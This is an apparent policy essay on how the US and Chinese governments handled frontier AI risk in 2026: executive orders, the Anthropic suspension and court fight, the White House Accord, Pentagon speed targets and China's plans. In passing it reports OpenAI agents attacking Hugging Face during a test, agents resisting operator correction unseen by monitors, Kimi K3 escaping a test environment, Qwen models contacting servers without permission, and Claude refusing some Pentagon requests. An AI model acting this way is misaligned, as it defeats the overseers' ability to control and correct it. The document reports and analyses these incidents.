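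He signed a revised order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead of the original 90.

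The order sets no penalty for companies that refuse and rules out its use to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. It does not mention loss of control. The main developers have separate agreements, also voluntary, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government body, under which models are tested for biological and chemical dangers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the Center to have a part in the new scheme.

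The order slows developers very little. A developer can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one, so delaying a release by a month need not delay research by a month. In September Trump put the American lead over China at about a year. Even the 90 days in the May draft would have used up only a quarter of that lead, and only if research had stopped throughout. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that 90 days is a real commercial cost to a company whose competitors don't take part. But a president who balked at an optional delay this short because of national competition either gave safety very little weight or saw no danger that the delay would reduce.

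### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed a mandatory delay. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, according to DW. The company responded by switching both models off for all customers.

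Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case of the United States using export controls this way. The administration had to stretch existing law because Congress had passed no AI safety law. It lifted the restrictions after 18 days, on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

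This is the clearest case in which the Trump administration gave up speed to reduce a danger from AI. It acted quickly against Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, and disrupted the company's business worldwide. A government unwilling to sacrifice anything for safety would not have done this. But the restrictions applied to foreigners, so the aim may have been as much to keep a cyber weapon from rivals as to make AI safe. They also covered the use of finished models and did not bar Anthropic from training better ones, though its research may have slowed because foreign staff lost access.

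### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

On 10 September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He was concerned that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it didn't win. Later that month, several industry leaders publicly asked for a slower pace.

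Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Reporters asked Trump about it in Ireland on 13 September. He said that "we could put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that these forces included the heads of companies that build most of America's frontier models.

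Trump went further the next day, writing in a post that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He blamed a conspiracy that only China was happy about. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* quotes the post at length. In another post, he attributed the worries to America's large lead and wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings a hoax and promised that robots would not take over the world during a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in front of a conference audience.

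Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but that the country was in an arms race with China. He said he found it odd that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Trump talks as if winning the AI race would be decisive, but he has not explained what the winner would gain. His remark about the golden goose suggests he was thinking at least partly of the economy. Spending on AI had produced a large share of American growth during his term, and stock prices slipped that Monday as investors considered a possible slowdown. A president who wants to protect a boom before an election has a reason to reject pacing, whether or not he hopes to dominate China.

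### The Accord, term by term

Two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed an AI safety agreement with the industry, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

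The companies accepted four layers of control. They agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
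| Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to see that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight | Aim to hold a meeting that reviews compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The first commitment goes well beyond the June order, because it covers training as well as release and deals with what models may do on their own. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and the promise that models will not hack is an obvious response. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment, which asks for controls on the sort of misbehaviour that could lead to loss of control. So Trump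 signed a precaution against something like the events he had just said would not happen.

The other three layers determine who checks the first. Their weakness is that each company chooses its own checkers. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the Accord provides no government auditor and no common method of testing. A company could hire a lenient firm and still keep its promise. The December dates help a little because outsiders can find out whether a company has an auditor by New Year, though they will learn less about the audit's quality.

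None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. The signatories promise to fix the problems they find, but not to wait until the fixes are done. Signatories that keep every term are still free to develop AI as fast as before, apart from the time that monitoring and repairs take.

They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. These meetings could become a way to pace development, but competitors that coordinate their speed may break antitrust law. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, which a voluntary accord can't provide. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination. The Accord leaves open whether its terms should become law "over time". Biden had obtained voluntary promises from a similar group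 of companies in 2023, when their models were far weaker. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no sign in early October that Trump's new AI task force would enforce the Accord.

### Selling chips to the rival

Frontier AI depends on large numbers of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. An American government determined to get as far ahead of China as possible would keep all advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Trump continued to withhold Blackwell, the generation after the H200, but in November 2026 he told Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips too in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

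The administration has been stricter about indirect access. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains. The exemption protects the foreign business of American cloud companies. It may also leave a gap if Chinese customers can rent the same chips from an American-owned data centre in Malaysia and no other rule prevents it.

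Trump put off tougher limits before travelling to China that week because he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". His cabinet disagreed about this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent openly complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict sales of certain Nvidia chips to China.

Supporters of the chip sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. Holding back the newest generation of chips also preserves part of the American lead. This policy makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead and make money, but little sense for one that expects the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world, since every chip sold would help its only serious rival get there first. The sales are good evidence against a single-minded bid for a decisive advantage,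 despite Trump's talk of winning. They don't prove that he thinks the gains from winning would be small, because he may not have connected his trade policy with that talk.

The lack of a state-run AGI project in the United States is weaker evidence. The Manhattan Project existed because no company would have built an atomic bomb for profit. Private companies are already spending enormous sums on frontier AI, so a government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible might well let them build it. But it would have to stop them from slowing down. In September, Sacks, who had by then left his post, told the companies that he supported their "decision to be responsible" if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should not pretend they needed anyone's permission.

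### Does the administration accept the risk or disbelieve in it?

Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins, the language of the Action Plan, Vance's talk of an arms race and the cancelled ceremony in May all show a strong wish to lead, and some show a fear of coming second. They could also fit leaders who know the danger and accept it for the sake of dominance. But Trump would then have to believe there is a serious chance of catastrophe, and he has said there isn't every time anyone has asked him.

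Disbelief explains his words much better. He has said that he has no concerns about extinction, that the things people warn of won't happen, and that the warnings are a hoax. In early December the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) still reported that he didn't share the fears. He may be hiding private doubts, since with an election seven weeks away and voters already uneasy about AI, he had good reason to sound calm. But the chip sales to China count against this reading, whatever he has said, because a leader who secretly feared a catastrophe and accepted the risk only to prevent Chinese supremacy would be unlikely to sell China the means to catch up.

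However, disbelief in AI's dangers does not alone explain the suspension of Anthropic's models or the Accord. The administration seems to believe in some dangers and not in others. It has twice acted on AI-assisted hacking, first when officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and again after the attack on Hugging Face. It also considers biological and chemical weapons risks worth testing for. Trump dismisses only the possibility that AI will take over or kill everyone, which nobody can demonstrate in advance. Frazier and Rozenshtein also describe a divided White House, in which Bessent and others took the risks of frontier models seriously enough to want the May order signed.

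Trump also shows some confidence when he writes that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. This implies that there is something to guard against and that he can deal with it when it comes. In June, the government gave an order and a company switched its models off within hours or days, which may have encouraged him. Such an order works as long as officials notice the problem in time and the company still controls the system, but it would not stop an AI system that had already escaped from the company.

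Trump sees no such danger in haste, so his refusal to slow down is almost no evidence of how much risk he would accept if he believed in it. Concrete incidents might change his policy, as they have already changed the rules on hacking within weeks. But they have not changed his stated view of the larger danger, which he called a hoax two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

### After the midterm elections

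Since Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, the administration has changed its tone more than its policy. In the autumn Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI. Later in November he told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. But in the same week he told Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in China that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and he has not proposed a law. The new chip rule and the dates for the Accord also came after the election, but both continue earlier policies, and there is no evidence that the election result caused them.

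The new Congress could do more when it meets in January. Crowell & Moring describe a bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require internal risk management and independent evaluation much like the Accord's. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Trump could veto either one, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

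## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department. In it, he said they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was referring to how quickly the armed forces should adopt AI that companies have already built, not to whether anyone should build superintelligence, so the statement is not a promise to run any risk to get ahead in AI.

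### "Imperfect alignment"

The sentence on alignment comes from a paragraph headed "Speed Wins". Hegseth begins the paragraph by predicting that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and says the department must therefore treat its adoption rates as decisive. Right after the sentence on alignment, he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to measure how fast its main projects put systems into use.

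Hegseth doesn't define "alignment." If he means it in the technical sense, he accepts that soldiers will sometimes work with models that misread or disregard what they want. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" this way, about the AI Action Plan and the department's own guidance. He may only have meant that it is better to start before everyone agrees. The text is ambiguous, but the technical sense seems somewhat likelier because the passage is about the risks of AI.

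If Hegseth did mean the technical sense, he knew of a risk from AI and accepted it for speed, whereas Trump denies that the gravest risk exists. The risk Hegseth accepted is much smaller, though. A targeting model that misunderstands an order could kill soldiers or civilians, but the department could then withdraw it. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that Hegseth was thinking of a system that nobody could withdraw. His stated goal, "Military AI Dominance", is also vaguer than a decisive strategic advantage. He describes it mostly as building on the United States' existing lead in military uses of AI.

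### Deadlines, and testing as an obstacle

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports to the Deputy Secretary. Each project had six months, until 9 July, to have its intended users demonstrate a first version.

| Project | Purpose | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI | Tests of semi-autonomous drone swarms by May |
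| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Launch announced on 25 June |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for working out tactics | Launched by May |
| Open Arsenal | Turns technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Launched by May |
| Project Grant | Replaces fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" | Launched by May |
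| GenAI.mil | Gives commercial models to the department's three million staff | 1.7 million users by July |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | Over 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil by July |

The department also wants the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That leaves less than a month for the military's own tests, unless it gets a model before release, which Trump's June order on frontier AI allows.

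Hegseth's treatment of testing is the most worrying part of the strategy. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list that includes contracting, hiring and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the obstacles, though he could mean that something is holding up the tests. A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

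The measures of success also encourage speed. Hegseth asked for figures on how fast projects field their systems, how much people use them and how much they contribute to missions, but not on how often they fail. Future funding depends mainly on use and contribution to missions. A project leader who holds a system back to fix its faults will therefore look slow, and may lose funding to one who doesn't.

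### What the department has delivered

Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the office had launched all seven projects, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) doesn't explain what counts as a launch. At the time, the office had only recently asked companies for Swarm Forge proposals, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and it announced Agent Network six weeks later. It is unclear how many projects met the July deadline.

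Stanley's main evidence was the war with Iran. He said that the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence together to help commanders choose targets, and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said in one passage that the systems cut targeting time from days to seconds and in another that they cut it from weeks to hours, though he may have been describing different stages of the work. He said that the technology works and that the remaining question is how to spread it, but he gave no error rates.

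The department has spread AI quickly. GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users when Stanley testified, although the office had trained only about one in forty of them. In May the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by July GenAI.mil had reached 1.7 million users and the department was testing AI agents for some of the paperwork that new software needs for security approval.

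Agent Network uses AI agents to scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War says the network doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the network "will undergo rigorous testing", so the announcement came before at least some of the tests.

### The dispute with Anthropic

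Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services. The department had already demanded this of Anthropic, whose account of the talks appears in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under special terms for government, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says that it then gave up all its restrictions except those against the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision.

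Anthropic argued that frontier models aren't yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. Pentagon officials answered that commanders have to know a model will do any lawful task they give it. The officials had some reason to worry. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, notes that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

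The talks collapsed in the winter, and on 4 March Hegseth notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Even so, American forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

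Anthropic sued twice, with opposite results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the department had wanted to make a public example of the company, in violation of its right to free speech. She permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, so the majority thought Anthropic's motives didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

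The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other federal agencies can still use it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

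The two sides still describe the dispute differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The company says it kept two limits, which are far narrower than the ones Michael described. He also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

Hegseth told the department to get the "latest and greatest" models, then shut out a leading developer. If he had thought a small lead in frontier AI would decide the contest with China, he would have had a strong reason to accept the developer's two limits, especially as the department says it already keeps people in charge of targeting. The Pentagon gave up some capability to protect its authority over how it uses AI, which is more than it has visibly given up for safety. But it still had eight other suppliers, so it lost fairly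 little, and most armies would strongly resist letting a contractor choose their missions.

### Trump's June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's rules on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. He promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This wording, like that of the AI Action Plan, comes close to describing a decisive strategic advantage, but his orders concern buying, testing and using AI.

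Trump also required every AI system that these agencies adopt to meet four standards:

| Standard | Definition in the memorandum, simplified |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives |
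| Controllable | People can monitor it and correct it when necessary |

Steerability is very close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. If Hegseth meant the same thing by alignment in January, Trump now required the quality that Hegseth had been willing to compromise on. A president's order outranks a secretary's, and Trump told Hegseth to bring the department's policies into line with the new order. He also gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and told them to prioritise research on all four qualities.

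The June memorandum softens the January position considerably on paper, but it may change much less in practice. Trump set no failure rate at which deployment must be postponed, and he still wanted frontier models available "without delay". Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that he dropped Biden's several layers of review before deployment. Hegseth's board can still waive rules that aren't in a statute, though it is unclear whether this includes the department's new testing rules. The most concrete requirement under the heading of assurance is that suppliers must not be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly resist the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

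Two former officials assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards, so that agencies can cut off a system once it goes wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights.

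The rules on autonomous weapons will be an early test. Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September to update them, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that people don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The military has still kept moving towards more autonomy. In April it quietly revised its targeting doctrine to describe future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

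### What delay costs

Stanley argues for speed on the grounds that waiting is dangerous too. Before Maven, he says, analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, and a tired analyst can miss a deadly one. Older programmes often delivered tools that were already obsolete. He admires Ukraine, which makes millions of cheap drones a year and adapts them to problems at the front. An army that fires missiles worth millions of dollars at $20,000 drones, by contrast, will run out of money first. Speed also matters for deterrence, since China may be more willing to risk a war if it expects American forces to adapt slowly. Findings by Congress's auditors at the GAO support the complaint about delay: weapons development stayed slow despite the Pentagon's earlier attempts to speed it up.

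Critics reply that a fast system helps only if it works. Defense One (2026) describes research that found AI agents can resist an operator's correction in ways that military monitors can't see. Commanders who can't detect such failures may trust bad recommendations or stop trusting good ones. The targeting doctrine itself warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". According to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026), supporters of Anthropic, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, go further and argue that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

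Hegseth's sentence doesn't distinguish between AI agents by use, but the risk of releasing one early depends on what it is for. If an agent that looks up regulations makes a mistake, somebody can usually correct it, and early release is a good way to find its faults. A fault in an agent that suggests targets may kill people before anyone notices it, and an enemy may be the first to discover how to fool the agent.

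The Pentagon made a version of the critics' argument in the Anthropic case, when it persuaded two judges that a model which might not carry out a lawful order was a danger to national security, even if its developer meant no harm. A commander faces much the same problem when a model fails because nobody tested it properly.

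## China's aims in frontier AI

American officials often cite China to justify rushing AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) summarises an argument he often hears, that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many people who make this argument also assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

China's government clearly wants to lead the world in AI, and its state media have rejected American calls to pace AI development. It is much less clear whether the government is trying to build superintelligence, or believes that building it first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The public evidence points against both but doesn't rule out either.

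### Adoption first

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an initiative called AI Plus. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), it aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so companies can meet them by installing existing models in factories, hospitals and government offices. A breakthrough at the frontier wouldn't by itself bring the targets closer.

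The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has the same emphasis. Yang (2026), in the Party journal article *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, quotes the plan's call to extend AI Plus and transform how the country produces things. Yang warns readers not to think of AI as "digital life", because such myths could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang describes large models as statistical systems that find patterns in data, and AI as a new tool of production in the Marxist sense. A leader who sees AI this way has little reason to expect an intelligence explosion, and even less reason to take risks in pursuit of one.

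Yang also acknowledges that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best training chips, and that its researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding new ones. Yang therefore wants China to stop copying the Western habit of piling up computing power and to use its factories and plentiful electricity instead. This is sensible advice for a country short of chips, which makes China's motives hard to judge. The government may stress adoption because it prefers that strategy, or because it lacks the means to compete at the frontier.

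Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits China's computing power, and that extra electricity can't make up for it. Chinese developers also have trouble attracting researchers. They pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If chips became plentiful, the Chinese government might show much more interest in the frontier.

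Chinese developers also give away many of their best models by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that anyone can run and modify them. In *L'economia intelligente*, an article from the Party newspaper People's Daily, Jin claims that Chinese open models lead the world in downloads. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let companies share their best models with the United States if it expected the best model to bring dominance.

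However, openness is also a good strategy for a developer that is behind. It attracts users and can win influence abroad, and the developer gives up little while rivals have better models. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) presents openness as a service to poorer countries and quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. China would give up much more by publishing weights if one of its companies took the lead, which none has done yet.

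Even official complaints about data centres suggest ordinary economic management more than a crash programme. In November 2026 the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, warned against a headlong rush to build computing capacity, as etnet's *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026) reports. Local governments had bought low-end and mid-range chips that couldn't keep up with large models, and risked being left with the debts. The managers of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, accepted waste to save time. But the newspaper objected only to useless data centres. It also described leading internet companies snapping up advanced chips and running them at full capacity, and it expected the sector to keep growing.

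Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Citing work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, they observe that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. They also urge Washington to avoid provoking a race, which implies that they think China's aims could change.

### Signs of a larger ambition

In 2017, before anyone had built a modern large language model, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country could reach that goal through industry, research and standards without building superintelligence.

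Some recent official writing is more urgent. In *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, an essay for People's Daily, Chen and Li (2026) write that AI is increasingly winner-take-all and that China must try to seize the commanding heights at the frontier. They are referring to AI ecosystems, which lock in their users once established. The prize they describe is economic, and although their language resembles Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, they don't mention disarming or dominating a rival.

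A better argument for a race is that adoption and AGI may be parts of the same project. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes developers in Wuhan who expect AI to become general by learning from the whole range of human activity. AGI would then further improve the systems' performance, creating a cycle in which using AI helps it to grow. The Wire China also calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China doesn't take the prospect of AGI seriously.

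If the developers in Wuhan are right, the AI Plus targets are not evidence that China is indifferent to AGI. Their route to AGI would probably be slow, though, because installing AI throughout an economy takes years. Americans worry most about the race to automate AI research, which a country could win without changing its factories. Developers who depend on public support also have a reason to describe their projects in grand terms, as Ovchinnikov did when he sought military money for Soviet biology.

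Some company leaders talk about automating AI research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". According to Vedomosti, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that one might even judge the AI revolution's success by whether it replaced the great majority of them. AI that could do this would effectively be AGI. Still, jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

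The Chinese government may soon own part of DeepSeek. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) cites a report from May that the state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a $45 billion financing round for the company. This would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of large language models. An investment this large would be better evidence of the government's priorities than a speech. But the fund might mainly want DeepSeek as a customer for Chinese chips. American investors have also put far more into companies that promise superintelligence, and few people treat that as proof of Washington's plans.

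Public evidence about China's armed forces is limited and concerns particular uses of AI. ETO lists a military technology fair in Beijing in May that included uncrewed vehicles and an AI system for maintenance. The Pentagon does the same kind of work, which doesn't require superintelligence.

China's published plans don't rule out a secret frontier AI programme. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years. A frontier AI programme would be harder to hide, however, because it would need large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce in China and which its best-known companies are also trying to buy. A large secret programme therefore seems unlikely at the moment.

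Outsiders can also read too much into the plans. Qian complains that Americans mistake the ambitions in central policy documents for achievements. Beijing writes these documents largely to tell ministries, provinces and companies what it wants from them. The documents are good evidence of those requests, which are mostly for adoption and self-sufficiency in technology.

### A fast horse on a steady course

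In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. He compared it to a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's leading theoretical journal, argued that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without steadiness. Chen and Li used almost the same words a month later, a sign that this had become the official line.

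The slogan implies that speed can be dangerous but doesn't specify whether speed or safety should take priority when they conflict. China's rules are more informative. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The United States has only a voluntary test, so China requires more of its developers in this respect. But the assessment deals largely with a model's output, especially about politics, and the rules don't apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. A developer could train a much more powerful system and use it for research without this approval.

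*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) traces references to loss of control through a series of other documents, and *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026) also mentions a standard that the government has since commissioned.

| Date | Document | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI safety framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
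| September 2025 | Expanded framework | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| May 2026 | Guidelines for AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it; users should have the final say over an agent's decisions |
| Commissioned by August 2026 | Mandatory national standard for agents | Basic safety requirements |

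China's regulators described a scenario close to an intelligence explosion a year before Trump called such warnings a hoax, so they are aware of the danger. The practical measures are modest by comparison. Building an agent that developers can monitor and interrupt takes more work, but it need not delay the training of the next model. A general AI law might go further, and a foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into one.

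The government has been more willing to slow AI down to protect jobs. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that on 24 October the State Council asked provinces for a "steady and cautious" pace of adoption in industries that employ many people. Officials must assess the risk to employment before they approve AI projects that could cause major job losses. Colville also describes threats to boycott Lao Gan Ma, a popular brand of chilli sauce, over claims, which the company denies, that an AI inspection system had reduced its quality-control staff from 600 to 48. The State Council's order is meant to slow the use of AI for the sake of social stability, and it does not restrain laboratories that are trying to build AGI.

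#### What the developers do

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, removed dangerous material about hacking from the data for one of its models. Colville notes that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test of cyber ability. Moonshot was willing to give up useful data for safety, but the precaution doesn't seem to have achieved much. In August another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, got around the barriers of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Alibaba's Qwen models have contacted the company's servers without permission, though follow-up research suggests this was probably an accident.

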